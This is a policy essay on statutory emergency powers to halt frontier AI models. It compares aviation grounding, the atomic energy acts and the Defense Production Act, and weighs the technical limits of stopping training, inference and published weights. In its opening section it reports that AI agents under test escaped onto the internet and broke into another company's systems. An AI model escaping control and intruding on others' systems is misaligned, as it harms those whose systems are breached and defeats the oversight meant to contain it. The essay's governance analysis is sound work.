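# Statutory emergency powers over frontier AI: proposals and precedents

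## What it means to authorize emergency action in advance

Advance authorization means passing a statute, before a danger appears, that lets the executive (presidents, ministers and the agencies under them) act once a stated condition is met. Under such a statute for artificial intelligence, a government could issue a halt order, requiring a company to stop training, running or offering a dangerous model, without first asking the legislature for a new law. The most likely targets are frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, which legislators usually identify by the amount of computation used in training, the cost of training or the developer's revenue.

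Legislatures often delegate part of their law-making power to the executive. International IDEA's *Role of Parliament in Delegated Legislation* (2026) uses the term "delegated legislation" for the decrees, orders and regulations that an executive body enacts under this authority. Emergency powers are also common. The Brennan Center, a progressive law and policy organization, counted 150 of them in American statutes, most of which no president has ever used, according to The Public's Radio's *President Trump is testing the limits of emergency powers again*. Comparable provisions for AI are rare. In *The Law of Stop* (2026), the law professor Oren Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found binding requirements about stopping in only seven. No American instrument written for AI confers a power to halt a system in operation.

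The gap became pressing in June 2026, when the US government used export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners, to make the AI company Anthropic bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. Weeks later, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped onto the internet and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, whose own defenses stopped them. Perez points out that neither the ban nor Hugging Face's defenses relied on a regime built for governing AI.

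### How it differs from other ways of acting

Ordinary regulation consists of standing duties. Under the U.S. Code's *General requirements* for aviation safety, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must set minimum standards for civil aircraft. Those standards bind manufacturers and airlines whether or not anything has gone wrong. An emergency power, by contrast, can be used only after its trigger, which is the event or finding that the statute requires.

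When the executive improvises, it acts first and its lawyers then look for the authority. *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule* (Goitein, 2025) explains that the US Constitution gives the president no express emergency powers, which is why Congress has granted so many by statute. Modern presidents have nonetheless increasingly claimed "inherent" powers. The Supreme Court has given little guidance on how far such powers reach, though it has made clear that Congress may constrain them when it acts within its own powers. Using a general-purpose power against an AI company is a borderline case. The power rests on a statute, but legislators enacted it for other ends, such as defense production or export control. If none of them had AI in mind, this use is formally authorized in advance but is closer in substance to improvisation.

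Constitutional emergency rule is much broader than emergency authority granted by statute. About 90 percent of the world's constitutions provide for it, according to *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions*, a chapter of the book *State of Emergency*, and at least 137 countries declared a state of emergency at least once between 1985 and 2014. Such a declaration usually suspends some individual rights and shifts power from parliament and the courts toward the executive, whereas a statute that lets a regulator ground aircraft does neither. *Constitutional engineering state of exception regimes* cites the legal scholar David Dyzenhaus's observation that every constitutional order has to choose between entrenching emergency rules in the written constitution and leaving them until an emergency occurs. Advance authorization by statute falls between the two, because legislators set the terms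 beforehand but a later majority can change them by an ordinary vote.

### The seven parts of an emergency power

A law that authorizes emergency action in advance has to specify whom it covers, what triggers the power, who decides to use it, what that person may order, who reviews the order, when it lapses and how operation may resume. *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions* has a similar list of six questions for constitutions. It omits coverage, presumably because a state of emergency applies to the public at large, whereas a law on AI has to identify particular companies or models.

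The grounding of an aircraft type illustrates all seven parts. In October 2018, a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed six minutes after takeoff, killing all 157 on board. The FAA grounded the type three days later.

The FAA's order, *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), applied to everyone flying the planes in the United States and to American airlines flying them anywhere. It did not apply to foreign airlines flying them between foreign cities.

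To take emergency action under the U.S. Code's *Regulations and orders*, the head of the FAA need only be "of the opinion that an emergency exists" in air safety and that it requires immediate action. On March 13 investigators had not established why either plane crashed, but new evidence from the wreckage and refined satellite tracking data made the two flights look similar enough to raise the possibility of a shared cause. That was enough for the FAA to ground the plane. A low threshold allows a regulator to act quickly but does not require it to. The FAA was still the last of the world's main aviation regulators to act, after China on March 11 and the European regulator on March 12, as Perez recounts.

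The U.S. Code lets a single FAA official issue an emergency order without the agreement of the president or Congress, and without the notice and hearings that would normally come first. In exchange, the FAA must immediately open a proceeding about the emergency, so the inquiry comes after the order rather than before it, as it usually would.

The statute puts almost no limit on what the official may order, allowing any regulation or order "to meet the emergency". The FAA used some of this discretion to make the stop itself safe. It let planes already in the air continue to their next planned landing, and it later let crews fly aircraft without passengers to storage or repair under special permits. An airline that disobeyed risked losing its certificate to operate.

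A court can review the order after it is issued. Under the U.S. Code's *Judicial review* section, anyone with a substantial interest in the order has 60 days to petition a federal appeals court, which may suspend it in the meantime for good cause. The court must accept the agency's findings of fact if substantial evidence supports them, so a challenger who merely reads the evidence differently will probably lose.

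Judges sometimes cancel a halt. After the Deepwater Horizon oil-rig blowout in 2010, the Department of the Interior ordered a six-month halt to deepwater drilling. In the Hornbeck case, a district court blocked the moratorium because the department had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The department then withdrew its order and issued another to the same effect. The district court held the department in contempt, but an appeals court disagreed because, Perez explains, the injunction bound only the first order and left the department's power to impose a moratorium intact.

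The 737 MAX order had no end date, but the FAA promised to rescind or change it once the ban was no longer necessary to address the emergency. Railroad law is stricter. Under the U.S. Code's *Emergency authority* section, if someone petitions for review of an emergency order and the review is unfinished after 30 days, the order lapses unless the Secretary of Transportation decides in writing that the emergency still exists. This rule is a mild version of a sunset, a clause that ends a power or an order unless someone renews it.

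Lifting the ban took twenty months. By August 2020 the FAA had traced both crashes to a common cause and published the repairs it proposed to require. It considered public comments, approved an amended design on November 17, and the next day issued both the final repair rule and the notice lifting the ban, FAA's *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2020). Even then, no existing American plane could fly until its owner had made the repairs, and airlines also had to complete new pilot training. Very little of this sequence appears in the emergency clause; it came from the FAA's existing process for certifying aircraft. AI has no such process, and none of the forty instruments that Perez examined fully specifies when a halted system may start again.

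### What a halt order can stop in AI

Grounding airliners works partly because they are few, registered and impossible to copy. AI models can be copied, which determines which emergency orders are worth giving.

A model consists mostly of weights, a very large set of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training sets those numbers by running large amounts of data through the model. Inference is using the finished model to answer a question or carry out a task. Both use computing power, or compute, which engineers count in operations (FLOP). A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies.

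A training run is the easiest thing to stop, because it needs an installation so large that it is hard to hide, and no customer yet relies on the unfinished model. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, puts the hardware for training a frontier model at 10,000 or even 100,000 specialized chips. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers want governments to build up the capacity for a halt, but the point about scale does not depend on that view.

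It is hard to set a threshold in advance because better methods keep reducing the computation needed to reach a given level of ability, by a factor of 3 to 60 a year according to the estimates that Barnett collects. A model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would, in two years, take a ninth of that at the low end of the range and 1/3,600 at the high end. A threshold fixed in statute will therefore miss more and more of what legislators meant to catch unless they update it. An order to halt a training run also has to deal with checkpoints, the copies of the model that developers save during training.

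Internal use is harder to police. A developer can run a finished model on its own machines for months without offering it to anyone, and a government may not learn that the model exists. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) treats restricting training, restricting inference and restricting post-training (the further training of an existing model) as separate capacities, because limits on new training runs do little about a dangerous system that is already trained. Training may occupy a whole data center, but the finished model can run on a few chips. A developer could easily obey an order to stop using it, but an inspector would struggle to confirm that it had. The concern is greatest with models that can do AI research, since they could speed up development of the next generation through inference alone.

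Public access is simpler because, where users reach a model through the developer's servers, the developer can close the connection, as Anthropic did in June 2026. Legally, this is a withdrawal, which stops further supply. The company can reverse it because it still holds the weights, but everyone who relied on the service loses it at once.

The law calls taking back a product already supplied a recall, but a recall cannot reliably recover the weights that some developers publish for anyone to download. The weights of the leading open models come to about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. A government can order the publisher to take the file down and can perhaps pressure the websites that host it, but it cannot find every person who has a copy, and someone who hands over one drive may have another. Barnett calls the verifiable deletion of weights an unsolved problem and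 says releasing a catastrophically dangerous model would be almost impossible to reverse. If the developer had shared the weights with only a small group, the authorities might still stop them from spreading, though they would have great trouble proving that they had done so.

For models with openly released weights, a power to halt is most useful before the weights are published. Legal authority is also not enough by itself, and Barnett and colleagues argue that the means of tracking chips and monitoring data centers must exist before anyone needs them.

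### The debate record

When a legislature authorizes emergency action in advance, the political argument over that power belongs before the law is enacted. By the time an official issues a halt order, legislators have either debated the power or missed the chance, so it is worth establishing how much they debated it. Six facts serve as a measure: when the text became public, how long legislators considered it, what hearings or consultations they held, how they voted, whether anyone discussed the halting power itself, and whether the power needs renewal. These facts make up the power's debate record, which can be compared across laws as different as the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and a Canadian AI bill of the 2020s.

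The vote is the easiest of the six to find and often the least informative, because a legislator casts one vote on a whole bill. The clause the FAA used to ground the 737 MAX, for example, descends from section 1005 of the Federal Aviation Act of 1958. When Congress reorganized the transportation statutes in 1994, it dropped the words "just and reasonable", which the notes in the U.S. Code describe as surplus. Congress amended the clause again in October 2018, five months before the grounding, but only to specify which agency's Administrator holds the power. That amendment was section 1991 of a large law with lettered divisions running at least to K.

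Everyone who voted for the 2018 law formally approved its emergency clause, but that is weak evidence that they considered whether one official should be able to ground a fleet based on an opinion. Whether a package passes by a wide margin or fails, the vote reflects legislators' views of the whole package and not necessarily of any one clause. Better evidence would be a witness questioned about the trigger, an amendment to narrow it, or a separate vote on the clause.

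## How Congress took control of atomic energy in 1946

Congress spent ten months in 1945 and 1946 deciding who should control atomic energy. Witnesses attacked and defended the proposed powers in public, senators rewrote the secrecy rules, and the House split 99 to 94 in a separate vote on sharing information with other countries. The resulting *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* made the government the sole owner of the material used in atomic bombs and barred private companies from producing it. Time magazine described the bill as one of the most sweeping laws in American history. Yet legislators argued far more about whether soldiers or civilians should control the monopoly than about whether the government should have one.

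### The War Department's bill

Americans first heard of the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime program that built the atomic bomb, on August 6, 1945, when President Harry Truman announced the attack on Hiroshima. By then, War Department lawyers had drafted a bill modeled on the project, with a nine-member commission that could acquire property, run research and administer its own security. Representative Andrew May of Kentucky and Senator Edwin Johnson of Colorado introduced the bill on October 3, and Truman urged Congress to pass it quickly.

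May, who chaired the House Military Affairs Committee, allowed one day of public hearings, on October 9. According to the Truman Library, Secretary of War Robert Patterson urged the committee to hurry and said his department wanted to be relieved of the responsibility. General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, testified alongside two senior science administrators, Vannevar Bush and James Conant. The Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project* (2010) recounts that they told members only government control could prevent the misuse of atomic power.

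Many scientists who had worked on the bomb were furious. Three of them, Edward Condon, Leo Szilard and Harold Urey, called the single day of hearings a "shocking abuse of legislative discretion", according to the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. Opponents of the bill opened an office in Washington, lobbied members of Congress and won the support of the Farm Bureau and the League of Women Voters. May gave in and added a second day of hearings on October 18. The House Military Affairs Committee's *Atomic energy* (1945) contains the record of both days.

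The scientists objected above all to military influence, because the part-time commissioners would have depended on a full-time administrator who might be a serving officer. They also disliked the penalties for breaching security, which historians report variously as five or ten years in prison and a fine of $10,000 or $100,000. In a petition to May's committee, scientists from Chicago and Oak Ridge made a complaint that applies to emergency powers generally. They described the commission as "virtually immune from outside criticism or review", because its own security rules could conceal the decisions people would want to criticize. Other physicists supported the bill. Ernest Lawrence and Enrico Fermi found it acceptable, as did Robert Oppenheimer, with some misgivings.

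May's committee still approved the bill, and its report, *Atomic energy act of 1945*, included a minority's dissenting views. In the Senate, Arthur Vandenberg of Michigan delayed the bill with a procedural maneuver. Truman withdrew his support as opposition grew, and attention moved to a rival proposal.

### McMahon's committee and the floor votes

Senator Brien McMahon of Connecticut had persuaded the Senate to create a Special Committee on Atomic Energy, which he chaired. Its members spent much of November and December learning nuclear physics, with Condon as their adviser. They held daily hearings until December 20, when McMahon introduced his own bill. They began hearings on that bill in January.

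In his February 1 *Letter to Senator McMahon Concerning a Bill for Domestic Development and Control* (1946), Truman praised the hearings for helping the public understand the problem and asked for an all-civilian commission. He also insisted that the government be the only owner and producer of fissionable material, since the drawbacks of a monopoly were "small compared to the danger" of letting anyone else have it. The War Department also wanted a government monopoly, but it and Truman now disagreed about who should run it.

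Two weeks later, news broke that Igor Gouzenko had defected in Canada, where the authorities arrested 22 people. McMahon called a closed session, at which Groves revealed that a British physicist, Alan Nunn May, had passed information about the Manhattan Project to Soviet agents. In response to the scandal, the more conservative members toughened the bill. They renamed section 10 from "Dissemination of Information" to "Control of Information" and added secrecy rules, which were the harshest part of the Act and outlasted everything else that was debated.

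The military regained some influence through the Vandenberg amendment, which created a Military Liaison Committee of officials from the War and Navy departments. The civilian commission had to keep this committee informed about all military matters. If the committee objected to a decision, it could appeal to the two service secretaries, and either could take the dispute to the president for a final ruling.

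McMahon submitted his committee's report, *Atomic energy act of 1946*, on April 19, and the Senate passed the bill unanimously by voice vote on June 1. The House moved faster. May's committee held hearings on June 11, 12 and 26 (House Military Affairs Committee, *Atomic Energy*, 1946), and May submitted his report on July 10. The bill was due for floor debate a week later (*Congressional Record*, 1946).

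In the 99–94 vote during that debate, members struck out a Senate provision that would have allowed information about industrial uses to be shared with other nations, according to the Evening Star's *Industrial Uses* (1946). Representative Charles Elston of Ohio had argued that the provision amounted to promising away industrial secrets in advance. The House passed the bill on July 20 by 265 to 79. Negotiators then removed most of the substantive House amendments, both chambers accepted the compromise on July 26, and Truman signed it on August 1. The new Atomic Energy Commission took over from the Army on January 1, 1947.

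### What the Act did

Section 4 barred anyone except the commission from owning a plant for producing fissionable material. Fissionable material covered plutonium, enriched uranium and any other material that the commission found capable of releasing substantial energy through a nuclear chain reaction. Laboratories could keep production equipment for research if the commission thought it too slow to yield enough material for a bomb within a reasonable time. Because this threshold depended on what the equipment could do, and an expert body applied it case by case, it was less likely to go out of date than a fixed number, such as the compute thresholds in AI bills.

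The commission also became the owner of all fissionable material in the country, including any produced later, and had to compensate previous owners. After sixty days, nobody else could possess the material without permission. Companies needed a license to transfer uranium or thorium once it had been mined, except in unimportant quantities, so the government could track the supply.

Congress wanted research to continue, so it told the commission to distribute enough fissionable material for widespread independent work, though never enough for one applicant to build a weapon. It also added an unusually strict recall power. The Act required the commission to recall material from any recipient who broke the safety rules or used it for an undisclosed purpose. The commission did not have to find that an emergency existed, and the words "shall recall" left it no discretion to let the recipient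 keep using the material.

Section 10 made data on atomic energy secret by default, reversing the usual presumption. "Restricted data" meant all data about making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material or using it to generate power, unless the commission decided that publication would do no harm. Such information was therefore secret from the moment anyone thought of it, even a scientist with no government connection, a doctrine lawyers later called "born secret". The 1946 Act and its successor were the only American statutes to set up a program for restricting information, according to a history of classification that the Federation of American Scientists hosts.

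The penalties for disclosing restricted data depended on intent. Someone who had reason to believe the data would be used to harm the United States or help a foreign nation faced up to ten years in prison and a $10,000 fine. If the person intended to give a foreign nation an advantage, the maximum rose to twenty years and $20,000. A court could impose death or life imprisonment only if the person intended to injure the United States and the jury recommended it. These punishments were heavier than the ones in the War Department's bill that had alarmed scientists, although no prosecution could begin unless the Attorney General expressly directed it.

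Five full-time commissioners held these powers. The president appointed them with the Senate's consent and could remove them for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The commission could make weapons only with the president's express consent, which it had to obtain at least once a year. The weapons were at first in civilian custody, but the military obtained custody of nearly all of them from the Eisenhower administration onward, according to The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. The military still needed presidential authority to use them.

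Congress kept two controls for itself. Before the commission could license any civilian use of atomic energy, it had to send Congress a report on the likely social, economic and international effects and then wait until Congress had been in session for ninety days. If Congress did nothing, the commission could go ahead. But exchanging industrial information with other nations remained banned until Congress declared, by joint resolution, that effective international safeguards existed, so inaction kept the ban in place. A legislature that wants to control the restart of a halted AI system could use either method, and the choice matters a good deal when legislators are busy or evenly divided.

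### What Congress debated and what it did not know

The debate record of 1946 is strong. The final bill was public for seven months before the House voted on it, two committees heard witnesses, and the public campaign helped to sink the first proposal. The record is weaker on the ban itself. Time's *All Over Again* summarizes the senators' five months of argument as a dispute over whether civilians or the military should guard the secret. Some witnesses questioned how far the government should go. Szilard and another physicist, Herbert Anderson, warned in October 1945 that strict controls would keep young scientists out of the field, and the Nuclear Museum describes how scientists in Chicago recruited the law professor Edward Levi to argue that government should not decide how research is best done. But these were mainly arguments for freer research, and few people were asking for a private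 right to make plutonium.

Congress gave the powers no expiry date. It acknowledged in section 1 that the effects of civilian atomic energy could not yet be determined and that any legislation would need revision "from time to time". It also created a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy to oversee the commission. The committee could write legislation and see secret information that other members of Congress could not, which made it one of the most powerful committees in the history of Congress. This only partly addressed the complaint in the scientists' petition, because the public still could not see what the committee saw.

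Secrecy also kept legislators from learning about wartime agreements that might have changed the law. Britain and Canada had contributed scientists and technology to the Manhattan Project in return for promises about sharing the results after the war. President Roosevelt made the most important promises in the Quebec Agreement of 1943, an executive agreement that he never sent to the Senate. He and Winston Churchill signed another agreement at Hyde Park in 1944, but the American copy was later lost among Roosevelt's papers, and American officials were puzzled when the British mentioned it. Congress voted to stop sharing atomic information with its allies without having seen either agreement. McMahon told Churchill in 1952, "If we had seen this Agreement, there would have been no McMahon Act." The cutoff angered the British and led them to develop their own nuclear weapons. Congress did not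 amend the law to restore cooperation until 1958.

Months of testimony did not reveal the Quebec Agreement, which the executive had kept secret from Congress. The length of the hearings on an emergency law is therefore an unreliable guide to its quality. Legislators writing AI laws face a similar problem, except that companies as well as intelligence agencies may be keeping relevant facts secret.

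### Private licenses and a power to suspend them

The 1946 Act left little room for a private nuclear power industry, and President Eisenhower wanted one. The Atomic Energy Commission sent Congress draft amendments in 1953, and Representative William Cole of New York introduced a bill on June 30, 1954. The House passed it by 231 to 154 and the Senate by 57 to 28, and Eisenhower signed it on August 30 as the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. The law allowed private companies to build and run reactors under license. According to the official history by Alice Buck, it made a nuclear industry possible and let the United States share the technology with other nations.

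Once private companies could operate reactors, the government needed a way to take back control in a crisis. Congress provided one in section 108, now in the U.S. Code under the title *Suspension of licenses during war or national emergency*. After Congress declares a war or national emergency, the commission may suspend any license if it judges this necessary to "the common defense and security". While the war or emergency lasts, it may also send people into a plant to recover nuclear material, or order the plant to operate.

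The last of these powers is easy to overlook because most proposals for AI emergencies assume that the government will want a system turned off. In wartime, it may instead want to keep the system running under government direction. The commission's rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Suspension and operation in war or national emergency* (1956), provide for compensation for damage caused by recovering material or operating a facility. They include no provision for paying a company whose license the commission only suspends.

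Section 108 is a close precedent for an AI emergency power that the legislature itself triggers. Congress must first declare an emergency, and the commission must then decide whether national security requires a suspension. As the statute is worded, a declaration by the president alone would not be enough. By contrast, the FAA's grounding of the 737 MAX required only one official's opinion.

This safeguard delays use of the power and may mean it is never used. If intelligence officers discovered a plot to seize material from a reactor while Congress was in recess, the commission could not use section 108 until both chambers had returned and voted. By then the thieves might be gone. The clause also would not help with a dangerous design fault in peacetime. The commission would instead need its ordinary powers to revoke or modify licenses, which the 1954 Act covers in separate sections. Congress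 has not formally declared war since 1942, so the wartime half of section 108 has never been available. A legislature that copied this trigger for AI would still need a faster power for accidents.

Companies at least know about the condition before they invest. The Code of Federal Regulations' *License suspension and rights of recapture* makes every license under one set of nuclear rules subject to section 108. An AI developer with a similar clause in its license could hardly claim to be surprised, and it could plan a safe shutdown in advance.

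The 1954 votes are weak evidence of what members of Congress thought about section 108, because they voted on Cole's entire bill at once. The bill reorganized all of atomic energy law, from licensing to criminal enforcement. It went from introduction to signature in two months, though the commission had sent Congress its proposals a year earlier. Congress amended the clause in 1959 and gave it a new place in the Act's structure in 1992, according to the U.S. Code's source notes (2014), but has never given it an expiry date.

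### How well the precedent fits AI

Some of today's proposals draw on nuclear law. The ban on superintelligence proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar carries penalties like those in nuclear law, while current licensing bills more closely resemble the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. Whether it makes sense to draw on nuclear law depends on how closely AI resembles atomic energy as it was when Congress legislated on it.

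The largest difference between atomic energy and frontier AI is physical. The government could own all the plutonium in the country because plutonium is scarce, takes a huge plant to make and cannot be copied. A developer that hands over a model's weights, unlike a laboratory that returned its plutonium, may still have a perfect copy. The specialized chips used for training are more like fissionable material than weights are, since a frontier training run needs so many of them in one place. But chips also have many harmless uses, and the number needed for a given level of ability keeps falling. The amount of material needed for a bomb, on which Congress based its 1946 exemption for laboratories, did not fall nearly as fast.

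Model weights are more like restricted data than like plutonium, and the government has struggled to contain restricted data. In 1979 it obtained a temporary injunction to stop *The Progressive*, a magazine, from publishing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works. The writer, Howard Morland, had compiled the article from public sources, but the government argued that the information was still secret under the "born secret" rule. The rule gave officials the legal power to block the article, but that power became useless when a newspaper printed similar material later that year, and the government dropped the case.

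Ownership was also simpler in 1946. The government already held the plants, material and technical information of the Manhattan Project, which had employed about 130,000 people at its peak. Congress mostly had to move these assets from one public body to another. The ban on private production prevented an industry from forming and took little away from existing businesses. A similar law for AI would have to expropriate private companies or close down much of their work. It would lead to claims for compensation, and customers would lose a service they use every day. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 is a better precedent on this point, because Congress was then writing rules for private operators and chose to license them.

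Legislators in 1946 also had less need to imagine the danger. Atomic bombs had already left two cities in ruins, and on July 1, while the House was considering the bill, the military set off another at Bikini Atoll with members of Congress watching. The worst dangers of AI are still forecasts, though the security incidents of 2026 have made some of them easier to believe. A legislature acting on a forecast has more reason to require a trigger, so that the strongest powers go unused unless evidence of the danger appears. Congress needed no trigger for its 1946 monopoly, which applied from the start. But it closed the technology to private producers while admitting that it could not tell how valuable the civilian uses would be, and it changed that policy eight years later.

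The two cases are alike in that a national monopoly does not stop other nations. In September 1944 Bush and Conant estimated that the Anglo-American lead would last three or four years at most, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. Congress had prepared for an international solution in section 8, which let any later treaty override conflicting parts of the Act. In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented the American plan for international control to the United Nations. It would have created an authority with power to license and inspect nuclear projects everywhere. The Soviet Union refused to give up its veto or to let the United States keep its bombs until the controls were in place. By early 1947 the plan had failed, and American companies remained under a strict ban that did not apply to foreign governments.

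## The Defense Production Act and the 2023 executive order

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 to supply the Korean War, giving the president broad powers over American industry. Presidents have since used it for face masks, natural gas and mining. In October 2023, President Joe Biden used it to require AI developers to report on their most powerful models. In February 2026, the Pentagon threatened to use it to make Anthropic drop its restrictions on military use of its AI. Neither the reporting requirement nor the threat was meant to stop a model, and the Act's wording is much better suited to getting things made than to stopping them.

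### What the Act allows

Every power in the Act depends on "national defense", a term that Congress has repeatedly widened (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024, *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*). It now covers energy production, homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure, and the president can use the Act without first declaring an emergency. Colin Grabow of the libertarian Cato Institute complains that the Act has become a "general-purpose tool of presidential economic intervention" (*The Defense Production Act*, 2026).

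The original Act had seven parts, or titles. Congress let four expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a group that monitors federal spending. One of the four let the government requisition property and would have been the obvious basis for seizing a data center. Titles I, III and VII remain.

Under Title I, an agency can give its contract a "DO" rating, which puts it ahead of all unrated orders, or a "DX" rating, which puts it ahead of DO orders too. The president can also require companies to accept contracts, and can "allocate materials, services, and facilities" to promote the national defense. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (2026), the law professor Alan Rozenshtein describes how the government used these broader powers in the Korean War to ration aluminum and copper between military and civilian producers. He thinks the Trump and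 Biden administrations used them again to redirect medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic, whereas Bullock and colleagues date the last use of allocation to the Cold War. Either way, courts have had few chances to decide how far the allocation power reaches.

Under Title III, the government supports production that the country needs through loans, purchases and subsidies rather than orders. In April 2020, for example, the Department of Defense awarded $133 million for N95 masks. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026) announced up to $150 million for oil refineries.

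Biden used Section 705 of Title VII, which lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" when it is needed to administer the Act. The Commerce Department mostly uses it to survey industries that matter to defense, and it last surveyed the American AI sector in 1994. The maximum fine for refusing to answer is $10,000 (Congressional Research Service, *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*, 2026), which is negligible for a leading AI company.

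### The reporting duty

Biden issued Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. Section 4.2 required the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies developing or planning to develop "dual-use foundation models", which are roughly large general models that could seriously threaten security. Companies had to report how they trained the models and protected the training from interference, who held the weights and how they were secured, and the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to make a model do harm.

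Until the department wrote its own definition, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if it was trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Owners also had to report any computing cluster with a theoretical top speed of at least 10^20 operations per second.

Suppose a developer wants to train a model with 500 billion weights on 20 trillion tokens, the fragments into which software divides text. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations for each weight and each token: two to process the token and four to work out how the weight should change. The total is:

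6 × (5 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 6 × 10^25 operations

A training run of 6 × 10^25 operations is 60 percent of the general threshold, so the developer would not have to report it. Training on twice as much text would raise the total to 1.2 × 10^26, and the developer would then have to report the run. The developer could check the estimate against its hardware. With 20,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second but averaging 40 percent of that, the smaller run would take about 87 days. The same chips would pass the biological threshold in three and a half hours. Their combined top speed is a fifth of the cluster threshold, so the developer would not have to report the cluster.

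The order gave the government no power to stop a model. If red-team tests had shown that a new model could guide a novice through making a dangerous virus, the developer would have had to send the results to the Commerce Department. Officials could then have asked more questions, alerted other agencies or tried to talk the company out of a release, but nothing in the order would have let them delay it. The reports were still useful to a government that might later want to halt a model, because it cannot act on a model kept inside a company if it does not know the model exists.

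The Commerce Department was collecting information by January 29, 2024, before it had published any rule. Secretary Gina Raimondo called this "a survey", and the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers* confirms that major developers and computing providers responded. Earlier surveys had each covered an industry at a single point in time, but the order required reports "on an ongoing basis". Bullock and colleagues found this unusual and potentially troubling as executive overreach. They note that when Congress renewed the Act in 1992, President George H. W. Bush objected even to ordinary peacetime surveys as an intrusion into private business.

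In September 2024 the department proposed making the duty permanent, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). Companies would have had to report each quarter on training runs and clusters above the thresholds. Those with nothing to report would have had to confirm that, according to the summary in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, 2024). The public had until October 11 to comment.

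President Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, before the department had issued a final rule. This ended the instruction to collect reports but left section 705 unchanged. Later presidents could restart the reporting, or end it again, without asking Congress.

### Could the Act stop a model?

Bullock and colleagues at the Institute for Law & AI looked for existing statutes that could support a full system for tracking and licensing frontier AI. They concluded that a full system would require new legislation, but found two ways in which Title I might support a partial one. The government could allocate scarce chips only to companies that met its safety requirements, or it could order companies that fell short to prioritize work other than building dangerous models. Bullock and colleagues call this an "unprecedentedly aggressive" use of Title I and think it unlikely.

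Both methods would work poorly in an emergency. If a developer found that its finished model could break into power grids, withholding new chips would not stop the model from running on chips the developer already had. A high-priority order large enough to fill the company's data centers with defense work could interrupt a training run, but the finished model needs far less computing power and could keep running elsewhere. The government would also have to invent a contract whose real purpose was to obstruct the developer, which a judge would probably question.

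The Defense Production Act's conditions for controlling how a material is distributed in the civilian market are also a poor fit for AI risk. The president must first find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defense, and that the government cannot meet its defense needs without seriously disrupting normal supply. A president who wanted to ration chips because AI was dangerous would therefore have to argue that chips were scarce.

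Critics of the 2023 order argued that the Act is about production, not restriction. Bullock and colleagues consider this objection to the reporting duty legally dubious, and it does seem weak, since answering a survey restricts nobody. The objection is much stronger against a halt order. Even in the pandemic, they note, the government used its priority powers to speed up the manufacture of masks, ventilators and vaccines. There is no comparable record of using them to prevent a company from making something. A defender of a halt could reply that all rationing restricts someone, since the copper that went to shell factories in 1951 did not go to civilian manufacturers. But that rationing was meant to produce more shells, whereas an order to stop a model would produce nothing.

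The major questions doctrine makes the problem worse, because courts applying it expect clear authorization from Congress before they let the executive claim a power of vast economic or political significance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court applied it to reject a plan that relied on an old provision of the Clean Air Act to move electricity generation away from coal. Rozenshtein notes that the Court has since used it against the core of Trump's emergency tariffs, which rested on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. Forbidding a leading company to train or run its main product would plausibly count as a major question, and Title I does not mention stopping any activity.

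The doctrine would not defeat every use of Title I. The Act is explicitly a law for directing the economy, so Congress clearly meant to authorize some compulsion. Rozenshtein thinks a demand becomes harder to defend the further it moves from priority access to an existing product. On that reasoning, an order reserving a company's computers for urgent defense work might well survive, while a permanent licensing system based on chip allocations probably would not.

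Companies could also stop by agreement. Section 708 lets the president approve voluntary agreements between competitors and gives the participants a defense against antitrust suits. Bullock and colleagues suggest that developers could use it to pause larger training runs or set a common pace for them. This may be the Act's most practical route to a halt, but every important developer would have to agree, and a company racing to release a dangerous model is the least likely to sign.

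### The Pentagon's threat against Anthropic

On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him until that Friday to allow the military unrestricted use of the company's model, Claude. Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026) reported that if Amodei refused, the Pentagon would either stop working with Anthropic and label it a "supply chain risk" or use the Defense Production Act to make it adapt Claude for the military. Bloomberg's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) and the Associated Press' *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (2026) also reported the threat. Anthropic had refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for AI-controlled weapons, while Hegseth wanted it available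 for every lawful purpose.

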